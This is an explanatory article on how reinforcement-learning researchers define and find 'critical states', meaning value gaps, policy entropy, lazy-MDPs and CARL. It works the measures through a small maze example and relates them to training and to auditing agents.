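# Critical states in reinforcement learning: finding the few decisions on which a learned policy depends

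## Policies, values and the senses in which a state can be critical

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make a series of decisions. The program receives numerical rewards, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and Atari games, control robots and, more recently, use a large language model to search the web or repair software. A program may make thousands of decisions in one run, and most of them probably matter little. A *critical state* is, roughly, a situation in which the decision does matter. Researchers have used the phrase in at least half a dozen senses, and a state can be critical in one sense but not in another.

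### The basic vocabulary

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it deals with is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment changes in response. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, distinguishes a *state*, which is a complete description of the situation, from an *observation*, which may leave things out. A robot's camera image is an observation; the state would also include whatever is behind the robot. Papers often write the symbol for the state where the agent has only the observation, so a "critical state" is sometimes, strictly speaking, a critical observation.

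When an agent's observations leave out part of the state, it may need a memory. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that currently sees a door. Many places might produce the same view, and each might call for a different action. An agent that stores its past observations, or a summary of them, can often work out where it is.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It may always pick the same action in a given state, or it may assign probabilities to the actions and draw one at random. *Policy entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across the actions in a state. It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when every action is equally likely.

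An *episode*, also known as a trajectory or rollout, is one run from start to finish. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects during an episode. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Murphy calculates that with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to collect rewards sooner.

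Most definitions of a critical state rest on three further quantities. The *state value*, V(s), is the return to expect if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy from there. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if it first takes action a, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and only then goes back to following the policy. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

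A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. So a positive advantage means that an action is better than the policy's average in that state, and a negative one means it is worse.

The action value also has an optimal version, Q*, which assumes the best possible play after the first action. The choice between Q and Q* can change which decisions look important, because a move that is very valuable when followed by good play may be worth little to an agent that will blunder on the next step.

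Many training methods adjust the policy directly, using a *policy gradient*. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes the simplest loop, which runs the policy for an episode and then adjusts it according to the return. If the return was high, the actions the policy took become more probable in the states where it took them, and if the return was low, they become less probable. In this simple form, the probabilities of all the actions in an episode are adjusted in the same direction, including those of the many actions that did not affect the return. Over enough episodes the irrelevant adjustments tend to cancel, but they add a lot of noise in the meantime.

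### An example maze

A small maze illustrates these terms. At the start of each episode, the agent sees a signal that is green or purple with equal probability. It then reaches three places in order.

- A has two doors. Both lead on to B, and neither is better than the other.
- B is a ledge. One action takes the agent on to C, and the other ends the episode with a return of 0.
- C is a junction with two turns. After a green signal the left turn leads to the correct exit; after a purple signal the right turn does. The agent can no longer see the signal from here.

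Reaching the correct exit gives a return of 1 and anything else gives 0, with no discounting.

The trained agent remembers the signal. At A it takes each door half the time. At B it picks the safe action with probability 0.99, and at C it picks the correct turn with probability 0.99, whichever colour it saw.

We assess each decision in the maze using Q*, the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The agent's occasional mistakes at C therefore don't affect our assessment of how much is at stake at B. Published methods often use the value under the trained policy instead, which includes the effect of its later mistakes.

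The full state at C includes the colour of the signal, so C is two states that look identical to the agent. Such states are called aliased.

### The claim that a few decisions carry most of the outcome

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that for most tasks the essence of a policy lies in "a few critical states", and that elsewhere the outcome is much the same whatever the agent does. Their example is a self-driving car on a highway. With no other vehicles nearby, it hardly matters whether the car slightly speeds up, slows down or drifts to one side. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, only one response will do. However, their experiments were about people's trust in robots, and their claim that critical states are few rested mostly on intuition.

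Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *Ranking Policy Decisions* that only a small subset of a policy's decisions are better than a simple default action, such as repeating the previous move. They ranked states by how much the policy's choice seemed to contribute to success, then built simplified policies that followed the original in the top-ranked states and used the default elsewhere. In a grid world, a pole-balancing task and several Atari games, the simplified policies performed about as well as the originals, or slightly worse, while using the default in most states, often 90% of them.

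A good default partly explains that number, since repeating the previous action is the right decision on a long straight corridor. The experiments therefore support the view that learning added little in those states, but they don't show that the agent's actions there make no difference.

Language-model agents show a similar pattern. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, examined 294 states from 70 tasks in which an agent answers questions by searching the web. At each state they sampled new actions from the model, let it finish the task deterministically after each one, and recorded how much the final reward varied. The reward barely varied in over half of the states, while in around 10% its standard deviation was above 0.4, which is large. The runs were short, with about four states per task. The test also covered only actions the model was inclined to take, so a state where it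 always takes the same action would show zero variation even if any other action would make the task fail.

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) gives an example from software repair. Deciding whether a bug is in the parser or the optimizer affects everything the agent does next. Once the agent has decided to look at the test failures, it makes almost no difference whether it runs the whole test suite or only the failing test. The paper also concedes that options are rarely exactly equivalent and that real decisions lie on a spectrum. The number of critical states must therefore depend on the threshold for calling a state critical and on what replaces the agent's choice. Once both are fixed, the claim that critical states are few looks well supported in the settings above.

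### Three questions that come apart

Even if the claim is right, a "critical" decision can mean one that affects the result, one that the agent learns from during training, or one that an auditor should inspect. A single list of decisions may not serve for all three.

Whether a decision affects the result depends mostly on the environment and on some assumption about what happens next. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, define criticality as the extent to which the choice of action in a state influences the expected return. Their algorithm can learn criticality from the environment or accept it from a human, who might supply it without having watched the agent. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) similarly looks for states in which the action values differ greatly from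 one action to another.

Which states training learns from depends much more on the agent. Pernot and Retault call a state *routine* if every action that the policy ever takes there leads to the same distribution of returns, and *critical* otherwise. They prove that, on average, the policy gradient comes entirely from the critical states. If the agent in the maze always crossed the ledge safely, B would become routine, because the fatal action would have probability zero. The ledge would be as dangerous as before, but policy-gradient training would have nothing more to learn from B.

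*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states relative to the current policy in another way, as those where adjusting the policy brings larger gains in performance. In its example, an agent walks to a key, picks it up, walks to a door and opens it. One state in that sequence is critical because of flaws in the starting policy. A better starting policy would presumably have produced different critical states in the same environment.

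Researchers can also see rewards vary and blame the wrong decision. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that lack a tool when the user makes a request and get it one turn later, so the right first move is to wait. In one group of runs, the agent waited cleanly in every surviving run, but its reward still varied between 0 and 1. The first decision was the same in all of those runs, so it could not explain the variation.

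They therefore require three things of a state before training on it: the local reward must capture how the action affects success, some action must do better than a reference policy, and the expected reward must differ between the actions the agent tries. Training only the response after the tool arrived raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points across four training seeds. Training only the earlier decision lowered it by 4.5 points, though that figure is a single estimate.

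An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge whether a policy is safe to use, has a different problem, which is to find the dangers the policy misses. Huang and colleagues imagine a person who looks at the situations a self-driving car's policy treats as critical, then decides whether to ride in the car and when to take the wheel. Suppose the list includes red lights and pedestrians on a crosswalk, but not pedestrians crossing elsewhere. That omission is the most valuable thing to know about this car, but the auditor may have to notice it unaided, because a list computed from the policy's own values or probabilities can't be relied on to flag a danger that the policy never learned to recognise.

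An auditor may also care about states in which nothing goes wrong, such as one where the agent does the right thing but is pursuing a goal that will make it act wrongly elsewhere. The auditor may also want to know what the agent was responding to. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes methods that identify important steps in a run from methods, such as saliency maps, that identify important features of an observation. Feature methods can show what influenced an action, but *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues) points out that they do not show how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective.

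### The senses of "critical"

Some definitions don't fit neatly with those above. *Apprentice* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, forces the agent to make several mistakes in a row by doing the opposite of what an expert program would do. It then hands control to the expert and checks whether the expert can still recover. A step is more critical if fewer consecutive mistakes are enough to prevent recovery.

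*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) uses only recordings, without access to the actions or the policy. It trains one model to predict the return from the sequence of states and uses that model to find the few states that matter most. The approach is attractive when only video is available, but it seems liable to confuse states that predict the return with states where a decision affects it. For example, a frame of the agent falling off a ledge predicts a return of 0 very well, even though the agent has no decision left to make by then.

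Researchers have even used policy entropy in opposite ways to identify critical states. Huang and colleagues look for low entropy, because their agents learn to act randomly wherever the choice doesn't matter. Shen and colleagues look for high entropy, on the theory that a model hesitates when several options look plausible and the choice matters. Because usage is so unsettled, it is safest to pair each sense of "critical" with the question it answers.

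| A state is critical when... | Question |
|---|---|
| its actions differ widely in expected return (a large value gap) | How much does the choice matter here? |
| the policy's probabilities are unusually concentrated, or unusually spread out (policy entropy) | How settled is the agent's choice? |
| return falls when a default action replaces the agent's own (action replacement) | Does the learned choice beat a simple substitute? |
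| the actions the agent tries lead to different returns, and it could do better | Would training on this decision help? |
| a few mistakes in a row make failure irreversible | How much error can the agent recover from? |
| its presence in a recording helps to predict the return | Which moments go with success or failure? |
| it looks the same as another state that calls for a different action (aliased states) | Does the agent have the information it needs? |
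| different candidate goals recommend different actions (a discriminating state) | Which goal did the agent learn? |

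## The value gap: how much the choice of action matters

The most direct way to tell whether a decision matters is to compare the values of the available actions. If the actions all lead to about the same expected return, the agent might as well pick at random. The *value gap* measures how much these values differ, and researchers calculate it in at least four ways. The formulas agree in simple cases but can rank states very differently when there are many actions.

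### Best minus worst

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, wanted one trained agent to teach another by telling it which action to take. The teacher could give advice only a fixed number of times, so it needed to save its advice for states where the advice would do some good. They defined the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions available in s. The formula comes from a 1996 doctoral thesis by Clouse, who used it to estimate how confident a learner was. In a half-trained agent, a small gap may only mean that the agent hasn't yet found out which action is better. Torrey and Taylor used the values of a fully trained teacher, which are a better guide to the state itself.

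In the Pac-Man experiments, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving the advice for states with a large value gap usually worked slightly better than using it all at the start, though the difference was not statistically significant for some pairs of teacher and student. Results improved further when the student announced each move before making it and the teacher stepped in only to correct mistakes. This makes sense because the gap measures how much the choice of action matters, not how likely the student is to choose badly.

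*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the same formula to make short video summaries of an agent's behaviour. The algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent in simulation, calculates the gap at every step, and keeps a fixed number of clips, each built around one important state. When a state has a larger gap than the least important one in the collection, a clip of the new state replaces the old clip. In the Pac-Man experiments, the algorithm ran for 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states, each including ten states after the important one.

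After adding a clip, the algorithm skips the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap. A more important state a few steps later therefore can't get its own clip, although it may appear in the one already chosen.

The most important states are often similar, and a viewer may learn little more from five clips of Pac-Man escaping a ghost than from one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces it if the new state has a larger gap. Less important but unusual situations can then stay in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS is still used for comparison, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

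Amir and Amir point out that measuring importance as the difference in value between the best and worst actions makes little sense when an agent has many actions, because it would never consider the worst one. A car can almost always swerve off the road, so almost every moment of driving would look critical by this measure. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also uses HIGHLIGHTS, but its definition of importance varies between environments, depending on the actions available.

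### Best minus average

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if acting at random would produce a much worse result than acting optimally. They subtract the average action value from the best one and compare the result with a threshold t:

max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) > t

Because the measure averages over actions, one terrible action among many good ones now has only a small effect on it. For a simulated car with continuous steering, they divided the steering range into 200 actions and averaged over them. They found this measure more reliable than their alternative based on policy entropy.

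The average gives every action the same weight, however rarely the agent takes it. Weighting the actions by the policy's probabilities would give V(s), and the gap would become the largest advantage in the state, which is close to zero wherever the agent chooses well. At the ledge in the example maze, the gap is 0.5 with equal weights, but the largest advantage is only 0.01 because the agent almost always takes the safe action.

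Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, average over a default policy of the researcher's choice. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment in reinforcement learning.) They give the agent one extra action, which is to be lazy and let the default policy choose. Every time the agent chooses for itself, it pays a penalty, η. They define the *lazy-gap* as

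G(s) = max Q(s, a) − expected Q(s, a) under the default policy

and prove that an optimal agent takes control exactly where the gap is larger than η. If the default policy picks actions uniformly at random, the formula looks just like best minus average. The difference is that these action values also include the penalties the agent will pay later.

This can matter a lot in the maze. Suppose the default is random and the penalty is 0.4. At C, taking control yields 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while a random turn is worth 0.5, so the agent takes control. At B, taking control would incur another 0.4 penalty and leave 0.2. A random step from B has an even chance of reaching C, where the agent can expect 0.6, so it is worth 0.3 and the agent moves randomly there. The agent would take control at both places if the penalty were below one third, and at neither if it were above one half.

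Jacq and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where the agent had to cross three rivers by slippery bridges. The default policy was random on the bridges and optimal everywhere else, and the lazy-gap was positive only on the bridges. In another grid, the default policy was random, and the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. As the penalty for taking control rose, the agent took control in fewer states, until it did so mostly to move between rooms or to reach the treasure.

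They also trained lazy agents on Atari games with a random default. In Gravitar, the agent scored almost as high as a standard agent while choosing its own action less than 10% of the time. In Zaxxon, it earned about 80% of the standard score while choosing less than 30% of the time. Each average comes from only three training runs. But random play is a much weaker substitute than repeating the last action, so the results are good evidence that precise control is often unnecessary.

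However, the lazy agent learned with the random moves in place, so it could look for routes on which a few random steps do no harm. An ordinary agent has no reason to do that. Someone who wants to inspect an existing policy would therefore be looking at the critical decisions of a different policy.

### Best minus second best, and variance

A third option is to subtract the second-highest action value from the highest. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses this version in its HIGHLIGHTS baseline and credits it to Huber and colleagues. The difference measures how much value the agent loses by choosing the second-best action, which is probably a more realistic mistake than choosing the worst. But it is zero whenever two actions tie for best, even if every other action is fatal.

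*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* uses the variance of the action values instead. The derivation starts with how unpredictable the return is before the agent acts, then subtracts the unpredictability that remains, on average, once the action is known:

Var(return) − E[Var(return | action)] = Var(Q(s, a))

The remainder is the part of the uncertainty that the choice of action explains. The paper calculates it by giving every action equal probability, whereas Shen and colleagues, in their web-search experiment, gave more weight to the actions the model was more likely to choose.

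In the maze, the two doors at A are both worth 1, so every version of the gap is 0. At B the safe action is worth 1 and the other 0, so the gap is 1 for best minus worst and 0.5 for best minus average. The gaps at C are the same as at B, as long as the action values depend on the colour of the signal. With only two actions, all four formulas put the states in the same order. The table shows what happens if the ledge has ten actions instead, each either safe or fatal.

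| Actions available | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two equal doors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 1 safe, 1 fatal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 safe, 1 fatal | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 safe, 5 fatal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 safe, 9 fatal | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |

Best minus worst gives every ledge the same score. Variance gives the same score to a ledge with one fatal action and a ledge with one safe action, although the second is far more dangerous for an agent that acts carelessly. Best minus average comes closest to what most people would mean by a critical state here, at least if it is sensible to worry about random behaviour.

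Variance can still be useful in training. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* treats the 10% of states with the highest variance as critical. In those states the agent takes the action it currently estimates to be best 95% of the time, and it explores more in other states. An agent on a narrow path between cliffs, for example, won't discover much on the other side if random steps keep making it fall.

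The first test was a grid of 121 squares, with a column of cliffs down the middle and one safe crossing square. Over 100 runs of each method, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest route fell from 22,815 to 6,450. The comparison kept the overall amount of exploration about equal, so the gain came from exploring in better places, though the grid's layout strongly favored the method.

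The more demanding tests were the Atari game Breakout and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The method earned higher returns than ordinary exploration for the last 97.5% of training in Breakout and the last 63% in Walker2d. In Breakout, the critical states were those where the paddle had to move towards the ball. Once the paddle was certain to reach the ball, the variance was low and the agent could try hitting it in different places.

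Changing the proportion of "critical" states from 5% to 50% made no significant difference to these results. This robustness is useful in practice, but it makes the faster learning weak evidence that a small set of states is especially important.

### Danger, recoverable mistakes and doorways

A state can be dangerous without having a large value gap, though the two are easy to confuse. Once the agent in the maze has stepped off the ledge and is falling, every action is worth 0, so the gap is also 0. The same is true of a car that can no longer avoid a crash. Huang and colleagues mention that their simulated car often got into such situations, because it could steer but not brake and the other cars were all slower.

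Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) object to the value gap for this reason in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. They also describe the opposite case, in which a car has other vehicles ahead and on both sides. Changing lanes or accelerating would cause a collision, so the gap is large, but the car may be safe if it is keeping a proper distance.

They tested the objection on a simulated highway, using a search program that controlled the eight vehicles nearest a self-driving car and tried to make that car crash. One version of the search was rewarded for finding states with a large best-minus-average gap. Another used a neural network trained on human judgements of which states were dangerous, and relied less on the network where its predictions were uncertain. A simpler baseline used only the distance to the car ahead.

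The next test measured what share of the states leading up to each crash broke a set of formal driving-safety rules. The value gap did only slightly better than the distance baseline. With the human judgements, the median share rose from 21% to 32% in one of the two traffic situations tested and also rose in the other.

So the value gap is a poor measure of danger. I would not count that against it as a measure of how much a choice matters, since the people in this experiment were labelling something else. When a crash is unavoidable, the gap should be zero, and an auditor should look for the last earlier state where another action would have helped.

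Recoverable mistakes are another hard case. Suppose a wrong turn at C led to a dead end and the agent could walk back out. With no discounting, an agent that always recovers loses nothing, so the gap at C would be 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a ten-step detour, the gap would be about 0.1. But for an agent that gets stuck in dead ends, the gap calculated from its own later behaviour would be 1.

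The choice between Q* and Q therefore matters most for an agent that recovers poorly from mistakes. Huang and colleagues define action values by assuming the best next action, while *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* assumes that the agent continues with its current policy. The current policy seems the better assumption for an audit, because the agent will be following that policy after a mistake.

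A *bottleneck* is a state that many routes pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms. It doesn't necessarily have a large value gap. Every episode in the maze passes through A, but the choice there makes no difference, and an agent that takes a wrong step in a doorway can usually step back. A ledge on a route the agent seldom uses may have a large gap without being a bottleneck.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) defines a related kind of state, called *strategic*. The method groups states that the policy is likely to move between, then finds the states in each group that lie on many of the policy's most likely paths to other groups. It also selects for strategic states that are far apart. In a grid of four rooms, the groups roughly matched the rooms and the strategic states were the doors. Unlike bottlenecks, which are usually found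 from random walks and don't depend on a policy, strategic states show where a particular policy is heading. Neither definition depends on what would happen if the agent chose a different action.

A doorway can still have a large gap if the agent plays badly afterwards. This probably explains why the lazy agent in the treasure grid took control at the doors. It moved at random in much of the rest of the grid, so if it missed a door, it might have needed a long time to find it again.

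The value gap is also distinct from the value of the state. A and B both have an optimal state value of 1, but the gap is 0 at A and 1 at B. An agent can be in an excellent position where its choice of action makes no difference, or in a poor one where a single good action would rescue it.

### Errors in learned values

We can calculate the action values exactly in the maze, but in a larger environment a neural network usually estimates them, and its errors cause errors in the gap. Suppose the estimates for the two doors at A have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-minus-worst gap would then average about 0.11, although the true gap is 0. With ten equally good doors it would average about 0.31, so A would look more critical only because it had more doors.

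True gaps can easily be smaller than that. When an agent acts many times a second, it can usually correct a bad action on the next frame, and the values of consecutive states are almost equal. In an open corridor with a discount factor of 0.99, a step in the wrong direction delays reaching the goal by two steps, which lowers the value by about 2%. An error of a few per cent in the estimates is enough to hide this gap. A car that slowly drifts off the road may not pass through any state with a large gap until it is nearly too late, even though the drift as a whole is a serious mistake.

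Discounting can also distort comparisons between states. In the treasure grid, Jacq and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst action values mostly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure. This is probably because discounting shrinks all the action values far from the reward, along with the differences between them. The gap between the best and second-best values highlighted the whole optimal route about equally. Only the lazy-gap picked out the key, the doors and the treasure.

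Value estimates tend to be worst where the agent has little experience, and a value gap always depends on the values of actions that the agent seldom takes. A well-trained agent rarely steps off the ledge at B, so it has few recent examples of the result. If it has never fallen, the network's estimate is a guess. Amir and Amir worry that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important, and they suggest combining the values of several agents. That should help if the agents misjudge different states, but not if they all trained in an environment where the danger never occurred.

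*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues for looking beyond the states with the largest value differences, because those states tend to show an agent at its best and people also need to understand its limitations.

Finally, the researcher has to decide how large a gap makes a state critical. The gap is measured in units of reward, so a threshold that works in one game doesn't transfer to another. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one for each pair of teacher and student. In Pac-Man, the most effective thresholds ranged from 20 to 250 points. Taking the top 10% of states avoids the problem of units, but it labels 10% of states critical even in an environment where no decision matters. The penalty in a lazy-MDP has a clear meaning, since it is the reward subtracted each time the agent takes control,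 but the researcher still has to set it.

### Scoring whole runs

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extend the value gap from single states to whole runs. They multiply the best-minus-worst gap in each state by a second term and average the result over the run. They tried several versions of the second term, including one that measures how decisive the policy is. Their preferred version, V-Goal, divides the value of the current state by the value of the final state and ignores the sign. They intend it to measure how close the agent is to its goal.

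The score was tested on runs collected throughout training, both good and bad. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five runs with the highest average gap earned a mean reward of 117 and all lasted until the 1,000-step limit. The top five by V-Goal earned a mean reward of 207 and took 319 steps on average. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the difference was tiny, at 68.8 steps against 70.0.

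Next, they took the best run chosen by each method, forced a different action at each state in turn, and let the policy continue. Every change to the V-Goal run made it longer in Acrobot and reduced the reward in LunarLander. Some changes to the run chosen by the gap alone improved it.

These tests show that V-Goal is better at finding good runs, which is different from finding important decisions. Multiplying by the state value favours runs that spend their time in high-value states, and the method also picks the run with the best outcome from its top-ranked group. Sorting the runs by reward would be a simpler way to find good ones. The results also depend heavily on how the state value is scaled. Another version, which rescales it between a known minimum and maximum, earned only 121 in LunarLander. In Acrobot each step gives a reward of -1, so state values are most negative far from the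 goal. The V-Goal ratio should therefore be largest there, whereas a measure of closeness to the goal would be largest near it.

The maze shows that a run can contain important decisions without being a good run. If we use optimal values and set the value of the goal to 1, a successful run has gaps of 0, 1 and 1 and an average score of 0.67. A run that ends with a wrong turn at C gets the same score because it passes through the same three states.

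Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that ranking runs is less informative once an agent is fully trained, because its runs are nearly all equally good. For such agents, they suggest finding the few critical states within a single run and testing alternatives only from those states.

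## Policy entropy and where the learning signal comes from

The value gap depends on what an agent's actions lead to. Policy entropy depends only on how likely the agent is to take each action, so anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate it without estimating any values. The formula is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Two equally likely actions give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and ten give 2.30.

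Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold, whereas Shen and colleagues look for high entropy, as does much recent research on training language models to reason. These definitions conflict, but they mostly serve different purposes. Low entropy can show where an agent has learned that only one action will do, while high entropy shows where it hasn't settled on an action and may still have something to learn. Both interpretations depend on a further assumption and can be wrong.

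### Low entropy as a sign of high stakes

Ordinary training rewards an agent only for its return, so it has no reason to stay random when the choice doesn't matter. In the example maze, an agent that always takes the left door at A earns as much as one that alternates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training can produce a policy that is practically deterministic everywhere, which would make every state critical by their definition.

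They avoid this with *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus at every step equal to the policy's entropy multiplied by a constant, α. The best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/α), where the action values include future bonuses. With two actions, the probability of the better one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/α))

The entropy therefore depends only on the value gap divided by α, and a larger gap always means lower entropy. The trained agent in the maze behaves roughly as if α were 0.22. For an agent like this, a threshold on entropy is equivalent to a threshold on the value gap.

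Which states look critical depends heavily on α. If α were 1, the agent would take the correct turn at C only 73% of the time, and the entropy there would be 0.58, not much below the 0.69 at A. If α were 0.01, a gap of 0.05 would make the agent choose the better action more than 99% of the time, and many states would look critical.

Agents can also collect the entropy bonus without behaving randomly. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for trusting the value gap more than entropy, citing action clipping as an example. Suppose a car can turn its wheels by at most 30 degrees. A policy could spread its outputs evenly between 30 and 90 degrees, and clipping would make the car take the same hard turn every time. The policy's entropy would be high even if that turn were the only way to avoid a crash.

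Without maximum-entropy training, a policy's low entropy in a state is a poor guide to how much the decision there matters. For example, a language model is almost certain how to finish a half-written word, but only because the spelling determines the rest.

### Where the policy gradient is large

The case for high entropy comes from the policy gradient. In a state with two actions, for example, a policy might give each action a score and use a *softmax* to turn the scores into probabilities. The probability of the first action is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the first score minus the second.

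The state value is V = pQ₁ + (1 − p)Q₂. A small increase in p changes it at the rate Q₁ − Q₂, which is the value gap. A small increase in θ changes p at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying these together, and then by the average number of visits to the state per episode, gives the effect on the expected return:

gradient = visits × p(1 − p) × (Q₁ − Q₂)

The middle term is 0.25 when the two actions are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 0.99. Training therefore gets a strong signal from a state only if the agent visits it often, both actions still have a substantial probability, and the expected return depends on which one the agent takes.

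A related quantity is the standard deviation of the expected return caused by the random choice of action:

outcome spread = √(p(1 − p)) × |Q₁ − Q₂|

Training has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of episodes, and the return also varies for reasons unrelated to this state. That variation adds noise to each update, roughly √(p(1 − p)) times the variation's standard deviation. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore the outcome spread divided by the same standard deviation. A larger outcome spread makes the better action easier to detect, and halving the spread means that training needs about four times as many visits to the state.

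The table uses optimal action values to compare the maze agent before learning, when it picks each action half the time, with the trained agent.

| Place | Entropy before | Entropy after | Outcome spread before | Outcome spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two equal doors | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| B: the ledge | 0.69 | 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| C: the junction | 0.69 | 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Before learning, entropy doesn't distinguish the three places. After learning, it is highest at A, where the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome. The outcome spread at B has fallen to a fifth of what it was, so training would now need about 25 times as many visits to detect the same advantage. Much of the learning came from the ledge, but a search for high entropy in the finished policy would miss it. A search for low entropy would find it, but would also pick out every arbitrary habit the agent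 had learned.

The real gradient uses action values under the current policy, so the decisions depend on one another. At first, the agent takes the wrong turn at C half the time, so crossing the ledge is worth only 0.5 and the outcome spread at B is 0.25. As the agent improves at C, the gap between the action values at B grows towards 1, and as it improves at B, the share of episodes in which it reaches C rises from half to 99%.

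The formulas are also symmetric in p. An agent that steps off the ledge 99% of the time has the same entropy, 0.056, and the same small outcome spread as one that crosses safely 99% of the time. The first agent would learn very slowly from its mistake because it would hardly ever try the alternative.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) proves a similar limit for language models. If entropy was low at some earlier point, learning the final reward can't, on average, greatly change our estimate of which choice the model made there. High entropy allows a decision to matter but doesn't guarantee that it does.

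The derivation simplifies the problem by giving every state its own scores, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters in every state. An update meant for one decision can therefore change others, including some where the agent was already certain.

### Equal credit and bifurcation points

*Credit assignment* means working out which decisions led to a result, and many language-model training runs do little of it. A common algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the model try the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then gives the same credit or blame to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in that attempt.

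*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on better ways to assign credit. In one software-repair setup, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call on the third turn, GRPO penalises dozens of correct later actions just as heavily. Zhang estimates that in a task with 100 turns, the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker relative to the noise, but warns elsewhere that no universal rule depends on length alone. The warning seems right, since the noise also depends on how the actions are related and on what the algorithm compares each reward with.

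Zhang's survey uses the term *bifurcation point* for a state where the agent's action has an unusually large effect on the result. Such states are supposed to be rare and hard to recognise in advance. The evidence that they are rare comes from the experiment by Shen and colleagues, so the survey doesn't independently confirm it.

Entropy-based methods can miss decisions whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, because the policy may have low entropy when the agent makes them. Some of the methods in the survey instead analyze completed runs to work out how they might have gone differently.

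### Training on uncertain actions: CARL

CARL, the algorithm by Shen and colleagues, tries to find critical states while training is still under way. Its definition of criticality is

C(s) = standard deviation of R(s, a), with a drawn from the policy

where R(s, a) is the final reward if the agent takes action a and then always writes its most likely next token. With two actions, this is exactly the outcome spread above.

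About 10% of the states in the web-search experiment scored above 0.4. If the reward is pass or fail, the highest possible score is 0.5. A score above 0.4 then means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions lead to success, so the outcome of the task can depend on which action the agent samples. Choosing search terms and web pages tended to be more critical than reading a page or writing the answer, and early states tended to matter more than later ones.

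Measuring criticality this way requires many complete runs from every state, so CARL uses entropy as a substitute that takes less compute. Each action is a whole passage of text, and there are too many possible passages to list. CARL therefore samples a few and averages their negative log-probability per token under the model. Dividing by length keeps long actions from looking uncertain merely because they are long, but it can also hide a real choice. If the only uncertainty in a 50-token action is which of two equally likely names to search for, the estimate is just 0.014 nats per token.

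States with high criticality tended to have higher entropy. Shen and colleagues report a Cliff's delta of 0.42, which is the probability that a randomly drawn high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly drawn low-criticality state, minus the probability that it has lower entropy. Without ties, the high-criticality state would have higher entropy in about 71% of such pairs and lower entropy in about 29%.

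That is much better than chance, but rare states are hard to find with a test of this quality. Suppose that 10% of states are critical and that entropy follows bell curves of the same width for critical and non-critical states. A list of the 10% of states with the highest entropy would then miss about three quarters of the critical states, and only about a quarter of the states on it would be critical. Such a list may be good enough for saving computation during training, but it would serve an auditor poorly.

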